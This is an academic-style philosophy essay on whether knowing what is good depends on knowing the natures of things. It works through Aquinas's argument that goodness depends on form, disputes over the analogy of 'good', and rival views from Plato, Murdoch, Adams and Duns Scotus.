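# Can moral knowledge be grounded in knowledge of natures? The Thomist argument and its rivals

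## The question and the concepts it needs

People call knives, oak trees and human beings good, and they look for different things in each. A good kitchen knife has an edge that stays sharp and a handle that sits firmly in the hand. A good oak has roots deep enough to feed it and hold it up, leaves that open in spring, and acorns that can grow. It is harder to say what makes a person good, but most people would mention honesty, courage or kindness.

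Thomists, the philosophers who follow the theologian Thomas Aquinas (died 1274), draw a general conclusion from cases like these. They hold that what a thing's goodness consists in depends on the kind of thing it is, and that "good" does not name one quality that all good things share. On this view, knowing what is good requires knowing the natures of things. Thomists apply this to morality as well, holding that knowledge of how human beings ought to live rests in some way on what human beings are.

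What it means for an oak to be healthy depends on the kind of organism an oak is, as Schwartz (2017) writes in a dissertation on the English philosopher Philippa Foot (1920–2010). Someone who had never seen a plant could not tell whether an oak dropping its leaves in November was diseased or going through an ordinary part of its year. Similarly, a woman from a people who never cut anything could see that a knife is thinner along one side, but she could not tell whether the thinness was a merit or a fault, because she would not know what a knife is for.

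Philosophers dispute whether the same holds for persons. Foot thought it does. In an interview reposted by the blog Virtue Ethics Info Centre (2013), she said that we describe defects in human beings in the same way as defects in plants and animals, and recalled surprising an audience by telling them that moral philosophy should begin with plants. Others think a person could know that cruelty is wrong without any account of human nature.

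### What makes a thing good, and how anyone knows it

The Thomist claim combines answers to two questions, one about grounds (what makes a thing good?) and one about knowledge (how does anyone come to know that it is good?). The two answers can differ. If a fungus is rotting an oak's roots, the rot is what makes the oak sick, but a forester may learn that it is sick from its thin crown or from a colleague.

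Even if friendship is good for human beings because of what human beings are, a child need not study human nature to know that friendship is good. She might find it out by having friends. Conversely, suppose that God's commands alone made actions right, and that God issued them with human nature in view. Studying human nature might then be an excellent way to find out what is right, even though human nature would not be what made it right.

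The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aquinas' Moral, Political, and Legal Philosophy* frames the dispute among Aquinas's readers as whether the order in which people come to know things matches the order in which things depend on one another. All sides agree that human goods depend on human nature, in that people could not want or attain the goods they do if they did not have the nature they have. The disagreement starts from Aquinas's rule that one understands a living thing's nature through its capacities, its capacities through its activities, and its activities through their objects, meaning whatever they are directed at. If the objects of human action are goods such as health, knowledge and friendship, then perhaps people must grasp those goods before they can know human nature adequately.

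We also need to ask how much one has to know to know a nature. Aristotle remarks in *Physics* that a helmsman knows what sort of form a helm should have, while a different craftsman knows which wood to make it from. The helmsman can therefore judge helms without being able to build one. The claim that moral knowledge requires knowledge of natures is modest if this sort of familiarity is enough, but much more demanding if the knower needs a definition or a scientific theory. The knower also doesn't have to belong to the kind in question. Botanists can know the nature of oaks, and one can similarly ask whether an artificial agent could know what is good for human beings.

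### Three ways of using one word for many things

How much knowledge of one good thing helps us understand another depends partly on whether "good" means the same in both cases. Aristotle distinguished in *The Categories* between things that share a name and its definition and things that share only the name. Aquinas added a case between these two in *Selection from St. Thomas Aquinas*, an extract from his early treatise *On the Principles of Nature*.

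A word is univocal when it applies to several things in exactly the same sense. "Animal" is univocal when applied to a dog and a horse because it means "a living body with senses" in both cases.

A word is equivocal when it applies to several things in unrelated senses. "Bank," for example, can mean a river's edge or a lender, and knowing about one doesn't help anyone understand the other.

A word is analogical when its senses differ but are connected. One of Aquinas's examples is "healthy", which can describe an animal or its diet. The animal has health, and the diet helps to cause it. To explain what a healthy diet is, we have to mention the animal's health, but we can explain the animal's health without mentioning diets.

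"Healthy" has one primary sense, and its other senses refer back to it. Medieval writers also recognised analogies that rest on a likeness between two relations, which they called analogies of proportionality. Murray (2005), in *Talking about God*, gives the modern example of a computer "menu", where pointing to an item is to running a command as pointing to an item on a restaurant's menu is to ordering a dish. If "good" followed this pattern, one could say that a sharp edge is to a knife as deep roots are to an oak, because each equips the thing for its characteristic work. Aristotle left the matter open in a passage of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Murray quotes. He doubts that good things share a name by chance, and then asks whether they are called good because they come from one good, because they all contribute to one good, or by analogy.

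Medieval philosophers sorted terms into Aristotle's categories, such as substance, quantity and quality, but "good" belongs no more to one category than to another. They therefore classed it, with "being" and "one", as a transcendental term. Unlike "horse", such terms do not correspond to a common nature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Analogy*. John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan writing a generation after Aquinas, thought they could still be univocal. For a term to be univocal, he came to require only that affirming and denying it of the same thing produce a contradiction.

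Whether "good" is univocal, equivocal or analogical affects what knowing one kind of good thing can teach us about another. Someone who has learned from dogs what "animal" means does not need to learn a new sense of the word when she meets a horse. If "good" is univocal, the same is true of "good". If it is equivocal, knowing good knives teaches her nothing about good people. If it is analogical, she can carry over a pattern, but she has to look at each kind of thing to see how the pattern applies to it. The variety of good things does not settle which of these is right, since dogs and horses also live very differently but are animals in the same sense.

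### Natures, forms and ends

Aristotle used "nature" to mean a source of change and rest within a thing itself, which is narrower than everyday English senses such as the countryside or whatever is normal. Animals and plants have such a source, so they grow, move about or heal without anyone pushing them along, whereas beds and coats, considered as beds and coats, lack it. Aristotle repeats an example from Antiphon, an earlier Greek thinker. If you planted a bed and the rotting wood put out a shoot, what came up would be wood and not another bed.

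Antiphon took this to show that a thing's nature is the stuff it consists of. Aristotle agrees that the stuff is its nature in one sense, but he thinks the form is more properly called its nature, because we more properly call a thing what it is once it has fully developed than while it is only potentially that thing. A thing's form, or nature, is what makes it the kind of thing it is and fixes its characteristic powers and activities. Form in this sense is more than shape. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Form vs. Matter* (2016) points out, a statue with a human shape is not a human being, because it cannot think, perceive, desire or grow.

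For Aristotle, a thing's nature also gives it an end, something for the sake of which it develops and acts as it does. Only the best last stage counts as an end, so he calls it absurd when a poet says that a man has reached the end for which he was born. A living thing can also act for an end without deliberating, as Aristotle thinks swallows do when they build nests, spiders when they spin webs, and plants when they send their roots down for nourishment.

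Each kind of thing tends towards the same completion, he adds, if nothing gets in the way. But growth sometimes goes wrong, just as a doctor sometimes pours out the wrong dose. An acorn that turns into a stunted oak has fallen short of what acorns grow into, whatever anyone hoped to get from it. This is what Aristotelians mean by a standard that belongs to a thing's nature.

The same scheme applies to human beings. "A shelter of a certain sort" describes both what a house is and what it is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle likewise holds that a human being is something that lives a certain kind of life directed by reason, and that living that life is also what a human being is for.

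Knives fit the scheme only in part. Aristotle does explain a saw by its work. It has to cut, so it needs teeth of a certain kind, and so it must be made of iron. But the people who make and use saws supply that end, whereas nobody has to supply the oak's. Foot made a related distinction in an interview with the magazine Philosophy Now, where she agreed that artefacts, like rivers, have no interests. Bluntness makes a knife a bad knife, but it isn't bad for the knife in the way that a long drought is bad for the oak.

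### Moral facts and what "objective" means

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are about and whether any are true. Metaethical naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, which people can know in broadly the way they know other facts about the world. One kind of naturalist might say, for instance, that an act's being wrong is the same thing as its causing needless suffering, and then use psychology and ordinary observation to find out which acts do that.

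Non-naturalists agree that there are moral facts but deny that they are natural facts. On this view, we can learn from biology and psychology what cruelty does to its victims, but its wrongness is a further fact that neither science could state. Sceptics doubt that there are any moral facts, or that anyone could know them. Some sceptics think a person who calls lying wrong is voicing disapproval rather than describing anything. Others think she is trying to describe a moral fact, but that no such fact exists.

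"Natural" in "naturalism" has a different meaning from Aristotle's "nature". A naturalist can hold that goodness is a natural property and still reject essences and ends. Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) describes as a distinctive form of ethical naturalism, does make the kind of organism central. Thomists are harder to classify because they think that human nature is part of the world and that reason can study it, but they understand it through forms and ends, and ultimately as God's creation. Many naturalists would reject all three ideas.

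Here, a moral claim is objective if it is true independently of what anyone prefers or decrees. Such a claim can still be relative to a kind of thing. Daily watering will kill most cacti and keep many ferns alive, so whether it is good depends on the plant, but not on the gardener's tastes. Moral relativists usually tie the truth of a moral claim to the outlook of a person or a society. Foot wanted to avoid this. According to Gorevan (2009), in *Philippa Foot's 'Natural Goodness'*, she aimed for an ethics in which moral evil is a natural defect and not the expression of a taste or preference.

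Even the standard for a good knife has some claim to objectivity. People make knives for their own purposes, but they cannot make a blunt knife cut by declaring that it does.

Some philosophers also believe in absolute goodness, which a thing would have without being good of its kind or good for anyone. Claims about absolute goodness could be objective too, so a person can say that morality is objective without choosing between absolute goodness and goodness of a kind.

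The main positions to compare are these:

- Thomists hold that a thing's goodness depends on its nature, and they disagree among themselves about whether one must know human nature first in order to know the human good.
- Platonists, and Scotus in a different way, hold that "good" expresses a single notion; analogy itself, on the view that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scotus* attributes to him, rests on univocal concepts.
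- Peter Geach, Foot and Michael Thompson, the modern philosophers closest to the Thomists, explain goodness as being good of a kind, and Foot concludes, in the words of Levy (2009), in *Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness*, that moral defect is "a form of natural defect".
- Non-naturalists hold that there are moral truths which are not truths about anything's nature, and which would hold for any being able to understand them.
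- Kantians, who follow Immanuel Kant, hold that moral requirements bind every rational agent because it is rational, whatever else it may be.
- Naturalists who reject essences hold that goodness is a natural property which people can investigate without assuming that anything has a form or an end.
- Sceptics hold that there are no moral facts, or that nobody is in a position to know them.

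## Aquinas's argument that goodness depends on form

Plato's followers held that things as different as a meal, a general and a law can all be good because they share in one Form of the Good, which exists apart from them. A Platonic Form, written with a capital letter, is very different from a form in Aristotle's sense, which is in the thing whose form it is.

Aquinas relied on a short chapter in Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* in which Aristotle argues against the Platonists. Aristotle was reluctant to criticize them because they were his friends, but he thought a philosopher should put the truth first.

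### Why Aristotle rejected a single Form of the Good

Aristotle's best-known argument is that "good" can't express one universal notion, because people would then use it in only one of his categories, and they use it in all of them. They apply it to substances (God and the intellect), qualities (the virtues), quantities (a moderate amount), relations (the useful), and times (the right moment).

He also objects that the Platonists broke their own rule, which was to posit no Form for things that come in an order of priority, such as numbers. A translator's note to *Nicomachean Ethics.1.6* explains that one thing is prior in nature to another when it can exist without the other, but not vice versa. Substances are prior to relations in this way, since nothing is useful unless there is first a thing to be useful. Some goods are substances and others are relations, so by this rule the Platonists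 should not have posited a Form of the Good.

Aristotle adds that if all goods fell under one Form, one science would study them all. But generals study the right moment in war and doctors study it in illness, so even this one good belongs to more than one science.

These arguments are weaker than they look. "Famous" means "known to many people" whether it describes a general, a shade of blue, a date or a battlefield, though these belong to different categories. Military historians and art historians study different famous things, but nobody infers that "famous" has several senses. Christopher Shields, in *Good Bad Better Worse*, likewise judges that Aristotle raises real difficulties for Plato without showing that Plato had no satisfactory answer to them.

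A Platonist might reply that the theory covers only things that are good in themselves, and that useful things are good in a secondary sense. Aristotle responds by listing things people pursue for their own sake, such as intelligence, sight, and certain pleasures and honours, and asking whether the same account of goodness fits them all. Whiteness has the same account in snow and in white paint, but he says that honour, wisdom and pleasure have different accounts of what makes them good. If the Platonist answers that only the Form itself is good in itself, then nothing else falls under the Form.

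This addresses the dispute more directly, but Aristotle mostly asserts that the accounts differ. A Platonist would say that honour and pleasure, though different, share one goodness, just as snow and white paint share one colour.

Aristotle's last objection is that knowledge of the Good itself seems to have no practical use. He says that craftsmen do not seek it as a pattern for finding the goods within our reach, and he finds it hard to see what a weaver or a carpenter would gain from it. Even a doctor studies human health, or really the health of the patient in front of her, rather than health in general.

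This doesn't refute the Platonists, because a Form could exist and still be useless to doctors. But it is the part of the chapter that bears most directly on moral knowledge. A doctor needs to know about the human body, and no amount of knowledge about goodness in general would replace that.

Aristotle mentions possible links between the uses of "good" but illustrates only one, analogy, with the example that sight is good in the body as intelligence is good in the soul. The translator, in a note in *Nicomachean Ethics.1.6*, takes analogy to be Aristotle's own solution. On that reading, each good thing contributes to the welfare of something, but they do not all contribute to the welfare of the same thing.

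### From what all things desire to what exists

Aristotle opens the *Ethics* with the saying that the good is what all things desire. In *Of Goodness In General*, the fifth question of his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas uses this saying to argue that goodness and being are the same in reality.

Aquinas begins with the claim that to be good is to be in some way desirable. "Desire" here covers much more than conscious wanting. In Question 21 of *De Veritate* ("On Truth"), he gives the example of a stone, which he thought naturally tended to move to the centre of the world and rest there. He also says that everything that exists loves its own existence and does what it can to preserve it. In this sense, an oak desires water without feeling thirst.

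Aquinas next argues that a thing is desirable only so far as it is perfect, because all things desire their own perfection. "Perfect" here means complete. He then says that a thing is perfect so far as it is actual. An acorn is potentially a tree, and it becomes more complete as it actually becomes one. He adds that existence makes things actual, and concludes that a thing is good so far as it exists.

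Aquinas adds that goodness and being "differ only in idea". We can think of the same staircase as going up or as going down. Similarly, we can think of the same thing as existing or, when we call it good, as desirable. On this view, everything that exists is good to some extent, and everything good exists. Philosophers call this the convertibility of being and goodness.

*De Veritate* contains a fuller account of what "good" adds to "being". Aquinas distinguishes three ways in which one notion can add to another:

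- "White" adds something real to "body", because whiteness is no part of what it is to be a body.
- "Human" narrows down "animal" to one kind of animal.
- "Blind" adds something to "human" only in thought, because blindness is the absence of sight and not a further thing that a person has.

"Good" cannot add a further reality to being in general, because there is nothing real outside being. It cannot narrow being down to one category either, because there are goods in every category. So it must add something only in thought. Aquinas says it adds a relation, in that a good thing can perfect something else by being that thing's end. Truth also perfects, but it perfects only minds, and only through their understanding of what something is. Understanding what bread is improves a hungry woman's mind, but she still needs actual bread to eat.

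The weakest step in the *Summa* argument is from "all things desire their own perfection" to "a thing is desirable only so far as it is perfect". A deer desires grass because grass nourishes the deer, not because the grass is a complete specimen of its kind. Aquinas deals with this better in *De Veritate*, where he says that the good has the character both of what is perfect and of what perfects something else. Grass can be good in both senses, as grass and for deer. But a thing can also be good of its kind and bad for something else, since a wolf in excellent condition is a good wolf and very bad for deer.

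### Existing and being good without qualification

Aquinas holds that everything that exists is good, which might seem to imply that an embezzler is a good man and a rotting oak a good tree. He considers an objection drawn from Boethius, a sixth-century Roman philosopher, who wrote that it is one thing for things to exist and another for them to be good.

Aquinas replies in *Of Goodness In General* that we use "exists" and "good" in opposite ways. When Socrates comes into existence, he exists without qualification. When he later turns pale, he begins to be pale but does not begin to exist. Whether he exists depends on what he fundamentally is, and everything he acquires afterwards adds existence only in a certain respect.

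"Good" works the other way round. Socrates is good only in a certain respect if he merely exists as a human being, and he is good without qualification when he also has the perfections that complete him. In *Question Twenty-One* Aquinas says that an unjust man is good in a certain sense, namely as a human being, but that only a just man is good without qualification.

Aquinas also explains why the two words differ. When we ask whether something exists, we consider it by itself, but when we ask whether it is good, we consider it in relation to other things. To relate to other things as it should, a thing must not only be what it is but also act, and its actions come from powers and dispositions beyond its essence. An embezzler is fully human, but he lacks the disposition to deal fairly with others.

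On this view, badness is a lack. *Of Goodness In General* gives the example of a bad eye, which is bad because it lacks the power to see. Blindness takes away one of the animal's perfections and leaves the others in place. Similarly, a rotting oak is still good to the extent that it draws water and puts out leaves.

But not every lack makes a thing bad. An oak cannot see, yet this is not a defect in it. Aquinas allows for this by saying that a thing is not good without qualification if it lacks the final perfection "it ought to have". We cannot work out which perfections those are from convertibility alone. Nor can we just count how much actuality a thing has, since an oak covered in insect galls has many actual features that a clean oak lacks.

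### How form fixes what a thing ought to have

Aquinas answers later in the same question, where he takes up Augustine's claim that every good thing has mode, species and order. He explains all three by the thing's form. A thing is perfect if it lacks nothing that its own kind of perfection requires, and it is what it is because of its form. To be perfect, then, it must have its form, whatever the form requires beforehand, and whatever follows from the form.

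"Species" means the form itself, which places a thing in its kind. Aquinas borrows Aristotle's comparison of definitions to numbers. Adding a distinguishing feature to a definition gives the definition of a different kind of thing, just as adding one to a number gives a different number.

"Mode" means that the materials and causes are in the right measure for the form. A seedling, for example, needs enough water and minerals to build an oak's tissues.

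"Order" means the tendency towards an end or an activity that follows from the form. Aquinas says that everything actual acts and tends towards what accords with its form. Fire heats things, and he would say that an oak grows and sets seed because it has the form of an oak. The form thus determines what a thing ought to have as well as what it is, so an oak that cannot grow and set seed lacks something due to it.

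*Question Twenty-One* gives a slightly different account, in which mode is the limited way a created thing has existence, and order is the relation expressed by the word "good", that of perfecting something. But Aquinas is just as firm there that goodness requires all three. He says that even God could not make a good thing without them, just as God could not make a human being who was not a rational animal.

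In these passages, "form" covers more than a thing's nature. According to Aquinas, a man has a mode, species and order as white, as virtuous and as learned, because these qualities are forms too, although he could lose them and still be human. The argument therefore requires the claim that a thing's nature determines which of these further forms it ought to have, as well as the claim that every good thing has some form. Justice is due to a human being and whiteness is not, because virtues such as justice complete a tendency that human beings have by nature, and pale skin does not.

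A form makes a thing good only if the thing exists. Aquinas writes in *Question Twenty-One* that humanity is good only as it exists in actual people. He uses the same idea to explain why goodness has no place in mathematics, where a geometer studies what a line is and ignores whether any line exists. An oak's form sets the standard for oaks, but only an actual oak that meets it is good.

### Two accounts of how "good" is analogical

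Aquinas says that "good" is analogical when he divides goods into the virtuous, the useful and the pleasant. He compares desire to a journey. A woman walking to a friend's house values the streets only because they take her there. They correspond to useful goods, such as bitter medicine. The house corresponds to the virtuous good, which people desire for its own sake, and her rest when she arrives corresponds to the pleasant.

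Aquinas says that "good" applies chiefly to the virtuous good, then to the pleasant, and last to the useful. This is what he means by saying that it applies to them analogically, by priority and posteriority, rather than equally.

In this passage Aquinas distinguishes the ways in which a thing can be desirable, not the kinds of thing that can be good, so it doesn't show that "good" changes its sense between oaks, wolves and human beings. Aristotle's argument from the categories doesn't show this either, even if it works, because oaks, wolves and human beings are all substances. We therefore need to know how analogy works before we can say what it implies for different kinds of thing, and Thomists have given two main accounts.

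The older comes from Thomas de Vio, known as Cardinal Cajetan, who finished *De Nominum Analogia* ("On the Analogy of Names") in 1498. It contains the most influential theory of analogy among Thomists, according to Hochschild (2003) in *Analogy, Semantics, and Hermeneutics*. Cajetan distinguished three kinds of analogy. *The Semantics of Analogy* reports that he considered analogy of proportionality the most proper.

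In what he called analogy of inequality, a word has the same definition throughout, but the things it applies to are unequal in perfection. His example is "body", used for earthly bodies and for the heavenly bodies, which medieval thinkers believed could not decay. In analogy of attribution, one thing has the quality and the others are only connected with it, as when we call both an animal and its diet "healthy". In analogy of proportionality, each thing has its own version of the quality. We say that the eye sees and that the mind sees, because understanding is to the mind as sight is to the eye.

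If "good" is analogical in this last way, then an oak's goodness is to the oak as a wolf's goodness is to the wolf. Each has a goodness of its own, and neither is the primary case. Similarly, six is to three as eight is to four, and anyone who knows the ratio and is given the three can work out the six. We cannot work out a thing's goodness without knowing the thing it is proportioned to, so someone who knows nothing about wolves cannot work out what a wolf's good is from the fact that it completes the wolf.

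Cajetan has some support in Aquinas. In his commentary on Aristotle's chapter, Aquinas said that Aristotle preferred proportionality because it concerns a goodness that is really in good things. In *Question Twenty-One*, Aquinas also denies that a creature is good in the way that urine is healthy, which is only by being a sign of an animal's health. He compares a creature to sunlit air, which is itself bright although the sun causes its brightness.

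Ralph McInerny, a twentieth-century philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, rejected Cajetan's theory. According to the publisher's description of McInerny's *Aquinas and Analogy*, the distinction between attribution and proportionality is spurious and Aquinas never drew it. For McInerny, a word is analogical when it has several meanings and one of them is part of the definition of the others. The word works the same way whether or not the secondary things also have the quality in themselves, because that is a fact about the things. According to Danby-Smith's *The Scholastic Doctrine of Analogy* (1969), McInerny's main criticism was that Cajetan had sorted analogies by whether the quality is inside or outside the thing.

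McInerny's account fits Aquinas's division of goods well. To explain what a useful thing is, we have to mention the end it is useful for, so the meaning of "good" that applies to ends comes first. Aquinas says much the same in *Question Twenty-One*, where a thing is good primarily if it can perfect another as an end, and secondarily if it leads to such an end. He also uses "healthy" as his comparison.

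The primary case among kinds of thing is less clear. It can hardly be human goodness, since we can explain what makes an oak good without mentioning people. God is a better candidate, because Aquinas thinks God's goodness is the source and pattern of all other goodness. But he also thinks people learn words like "good" from creatures and only later apply them to God, and a forester who has never thought about God can recognise a good oak.

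A follower of McInerny could also deny that we need to choose a primary kind. Oaks, wolves and human beings would all be good in the primary sense, because each has an end that completes it, and only useful things and the like would be good in secondary senses. But then "good" would mean the same thing for an oak and for a wolf.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a medieval dispute over whether an analogical word expresses one concept or an ordered series of them. Aquinas denies in some places that an analogical word has one common notion, but in others he seems to speak of such a notion. So citing his doctrine of analogy is not enough to prove that nobody can understand "good" without knowing the nature of the thing it describes.

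### The argument step by step

We can put the following argument together from what Aquinas says about due perfection and about form, though he does not set it out in one place.

1. A thing is good without qualification when it has the actuality due to it.
2. A thing's form fixes what is due to it.
3. Forms differ in kind, and different things are due to things with different forms.
4. So what a thing's goodness consists in depends on its form.
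5. So knowing what a thing's goodness consists in requires knowing its form.

An oak's form gives it the powers to feed itself, grow and reproduce, so it should have working roots, leaves and acorns. Being unable to run is not a defect in an oak, because its form does not include that power. A sapling killed by frost in its second year was good in a respect, since it had working roots and leaves, but it never became a good oak.

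A wolf has the oak's general powers, but it can also perceive and move about. By nature it should have a keen nose and sound legs, so a wolf born without a sense of smell is defective, while an oak without one is not. A wolf that kills sheep is not unjust, because, as Aquinas says, all creatures share in existence but not all share in the kind of activity that justice concerns. Condemning wolves for cruelty would mean judging them by a standard that belongs to a different form.

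Human beings have these powers too, along with reason and will. In *Of Goodness In General*, Aquinas says that we call a man good because of his good will, not his good understanding, since he uses all his other powers through his will. An embezzler may be healthy, sharp-eyed and excellent at arithmetic, but he is not a good man, because he uses these strengths to rob his employer.

The human case is harder than the other two. The embezzler may reason very well as he plans his fraud. If reason belongs to the human form, why is honesty due to him, and not just cunning? These passages contain only the outline of an answer: the human form brings with it a tendency towards certain ends, and injustice goes against them. To complete it, Aquinas would need to say what those ends are and why they require honesty. He turns to human ends later in the *Summa*, in his discussion of natural law.

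Oaks also pose a difficulty for the claim that form fixes what is due. Old oaks regularly go hollow, just as young ones regularly put out leaves. Anyone who says that leaves are due to an oak and hollowness is not needs a way to tell which regular features express its nature. The argument assumes that there are natures that can settle such questions, but this is disputed.

### A modest conclusion and a strong one

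Even if the first four steps are right, we need to be careful about what "knowing its form" means in the last step, which moves from what makes a thing good to what a person has to know.

A gardener may know that an oak ought to come into leaf in spring without knowing why. If this familiarity counts as knowing the oak's form, as it does for the helmsman in Aristotle's *Physics*, then the conclusion that knowing a thing's goodness requires knowing its form is true, but it requires very little knowledge. If knowing the form means being able to define it, or to explain how an oak's powers arise from it, then the conclusion is false, because the gardener knows a good deal about what an oak's goodness consists in without knowing its form.

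She may also have learned about both together. Since the good is what things desire, someone who watches what wolves seek and avoid learns about their good and their nature at the same time. Thomists dispute whether knowledge of the good or knowledge of the nature comes first in the human case, and much of that dispute is about how to read an article on natural law in the *Summa*.

The argument does support a modest conclusion, that nobody can learn what is good for anything from the general formula of goodness alone. Someone who knew only that good things are desirable, or that they perfect something as its end, could not work out that acorns are part of an oak's good or that friendship is part of a human being's. She would have to find out about oaks and human beings. Aristotle's doctor likewise cannot treat a patient by thinking about goodness.

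People might need to study each kind of thing to find out what is good for it, even though they already understand a general notion of good. So the stronger conclusion, that nobody can have any notion of good apart from natures, does not follow. Keys and locks provide an analogy. A key fits a lock if it turns it. This definition is the same for every lock, so an apprentice locksmith can understand it before he has examined the lock on a particular door. But to find out which key fits that lock, he has to examine it or try the keys.

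Aquinas has a general notion of goodness that applies to things of every nature. He says in *Of Goodness In General* that goodness adds to being only the aspect of desirability and perfection, which belongs to being "whatever kind of nature it may be". In *Question Twenty-One* he says that wisdom and justice are special perfections, which only some things have, whereas "good" means something perfect without specifying how. God and every creature are perfect in this general sense. From this notion he argues that every being is good and that evil is a lack, and he does not need to study particular natures, such as those of oaks or wolves, to do so.

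His criticism of Plato is consistent with this. As Aquinas tells it, Plato noticed that we can understand good without understanding this or that particular good, and inferred that there must be a Good that exists separately from them all. Aquinas objects that Plato assumed whatever we can separate in thought is also separate in reality, when in fact the forms of things are in the things themselves. He also agrees with Aristotle that "good" is not univocal, so even if there were Forms, there would not be a single Form for it. He doesn't deny that we can think of good in the general way Plato described.

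In the same passage Aquinas discusses the Porretans, followers of the twelfth-century bishop Gilbert of Poitiers. They held that "good" refers to God's own goodness in "Man is good", and to a created goodness only in statements like "Socrates is a good man". Aquinas replies that any cause produces something like itself, so if God causes the goodness of creatures, each creature must have a goodness of its own that resembles God's. So we can call a creature good without adding a noun, as Aquinas does when he says that every being is good.

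A defender of the strong conclusion could point out that the general formula refers to natures indirectly. A thing is perfect if it lacks nothing it ought to have, and on Aquinas's view its form determines what it ought to have. Nobody could fully understand goodness in this sense without the idea of a nature, just as nobody could understand what it is for a key to fit without the idea of a lock. This is a fair point, but it requires only the general idea that things have natures, not knowledge of any particular nature. It also depends on accepting Aquinas's account of goodness. A philosopher who believes in absolute goodness would reject the opening claim that being good is a matter of having what is due to one's kind, and nothing in the later steps would persuade her otherwise.

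A Thomist could also reply that the formula is general only in its wording. Growing to full height completes an oak and becoming just completes a human being, and these are so different that "completes" may not mean the same thing in both cases. But opening a padlock is also very different from opening a bank vault, and "fits" means the same thing when we say that a key fits either lock. To show that "completes" changes its meaning, a Thomist would need an argument about the word itself as well as a list of what completes different creatures. Scotus, who held that analogy itself depends on univocal concepts, would not have expected such an argument to succeed.

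## The view that good is a single notion: Platonists and Scotus

"Good" may mean the same thing in every case, even if we have to study each kind of thing to find out what is good for it. Plato's theory of the Form of the Good is one version of this view. Scotus did not use the Form, but he thought that a single concept of good applies to both creatures and God.

### Plato's Form and its modern heirs

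In the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates say that the Form of the Good is the most important thing for a ruler to learn. Socrates first rejects two simpler accounts of what the good is. Most people say it is pleasure, but they have to admit that some pleasures are bad. More sophisticated people say it is knowledge, but when asked what it is knowledge of, they can only answer "of the good".

Socrates then compares the Good to the sun. The sun's light makes things visible, and its warmth makes living things grow. Similarly, the Good makes the other Forms knowable and gives them their being. Socrates doesn't define the Good, and he warns his listeners that he is offering only a likeness of it.

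The best reason to look for something like Plato's Form is that no ordinary feature seems to make everything that has it good. Sharpness improves a knife and spoils a toy, and boldness helps robbers as much as rescuers. Thomists can explain this by saying that each feature serves the ends of some things and not of others. But their explanation doesn't obviously cover every question about goodness. Even if we know exactly how well a tapeworm is doing and how badly the dog it lives in is doing, we can apparently still ask whether it is good that tapeworms exist, and this isn't a question about what completes a tapeworm or a dog.

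Plato thought knowledge of the Good was no substitute for experience. His future rulers study mathematics for ten years and philosophical argument for five, then spend fifteen years in military commands and other offices. They are ready to see the Good and use it as a pattern for the city only at fifty. So a Platonist can agree with Aristotle that doctors learn to heal by studying bodies. She would add that a doctor can't learn from medicine when a longer life is worth what the patient must endure or give up for it, and that the doctor needs knowledge of the Good to judge this.

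The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch defended a version of Plato's view without God in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). She describes a woman who thinks her son has married beneath him and finds her daughter-in-law noisy and childish. The couple then emigrate, so the daughter-in-law can do nothing more to change the woman's mind. But the woman suspects that she has been snobbish and jealous. She thinks about her daughter-in-law again and comes to see her as spontaneous and youthful.

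Murdoch regards this as moral progress towards a standard the woman could not state. She thinks such progress has no end, because we can always see another person more justly. She also doubts that anyone could define good as something else. If we say that good is reason, for example, we will have to explain that we mean good reasoning.

Murdoch did not think this standard came from human nature. She assumed that human beings are naturally selfish and that human life has no purpose outside itself. But the woman in her example improves by paying attention to one particular girl, and thinking about perfection in general could not have shown her that the girl was spontaneous and not merely noisy.

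In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), Robert Adams gives God the role that Plato gave the Form of the Good. He is concerned with excellence, the goodness of a beautiful proof or an unselfish act, rather than with usefulness or what is good for someone. He holds that finite things are excellent because they resemble God in ways that could give God a reason to love them.

Adams compares goodness to water to explain how atheists, too, can recognise a beautiful proof. People recognised water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it is H2O, and they can recognise excellence without knowing that it consists in resembling God. On this view, we need not appeal to a thing's nature to explain what makes it excellent or to find out that it is.

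A cook who accepts Adams's theory that excellence is resemblance to God does not thereby learn much about what makes a soup good. Aquinas also believed that the goodness of creatures resembles God's, and that each creature resembles God by being complete in its own way. Adams's theory conflicts with Aquinas's only if some resemblances to God make a thing excellent without completing it as the kind of thing it is.

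### Scotus's argument from certainty and doubt

Duns Scotus argues for a single notion of good without relying on a Form or on a theory of what goodness consists in. In *Philosophical Writings*, he calls a concept univocal if it has enough unity to pass two tests. The first is that affirming and denying it of the same thing produces a contradiction. "Bank" fails this test because "This is a bank and it is not a bank" can be true if we mean a riverbank and not a lender.

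The second test is whether the concept can serve as the middle term of a syllogism, the term that links the two premises. For example, dogs are animals, and animals can feel, so dogs can feel. But suppose someone argues that otters live in banks, and banks lend money, so otters live in things that lend money. The argument fails because "bank" changes its meaning between the premises.

Scotus gives several arguments that some concepts apply univocally to God and creatures. The best known concerns the concept of being:

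1. If someone is certain of one concept and in doubt about others, the first concept must be different from the others.
2. A person can be certain that God is a being and doubt whether God is a finite or an infinite being.
3. So the concept of being is different from the concepts of finite being and infinite being, and it is contained in both.
4. So the concept of being is univocal.

Scotus supports the second step with an example from early Greek philosophy. One philosopher thought that the first principle of everything was fire, and another thought it was water. Each was certain that his principle was a being. If someone proved to the first philosopher that fire is not the first principle, he would give up that belief but still believe that fire is a being.

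Scotus was arguing mainly against Henry of Ghent, a theologian of the previous generation. Henry thought that we have two concepts of being, one for God and one for creatures, which are so alike that we mistake them for one. Scotus replied that if this were a good answer, nobody could ever show that a concept was univocal. Someone could say that we have one concept of man for Socrates and another for Plato, and that we don't notice because they are so similar.

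Duns Scotus, in *Ordinatio I/D8/Q3*, considers another way to avoid the conclusion. Perhaps I am certain only that a thing is either a substance or an accident (a feature of a substance, such as its colour), and am unsure which it is. He answers that I can know something is there before I have thought of either alternative.

We can give the same argument for "good". Suppose a woman's sister writes to her that something good has come in the post. She trusts her sister, so she is certain that it is good, but she doesn't know whether it is a book, a cheese or a job offer. Her concept of good therefore differs from the concepts of a good book and a good cheese. She may not have begun to guess what it is, so she doesn't have a long list of alternatives in mind either.

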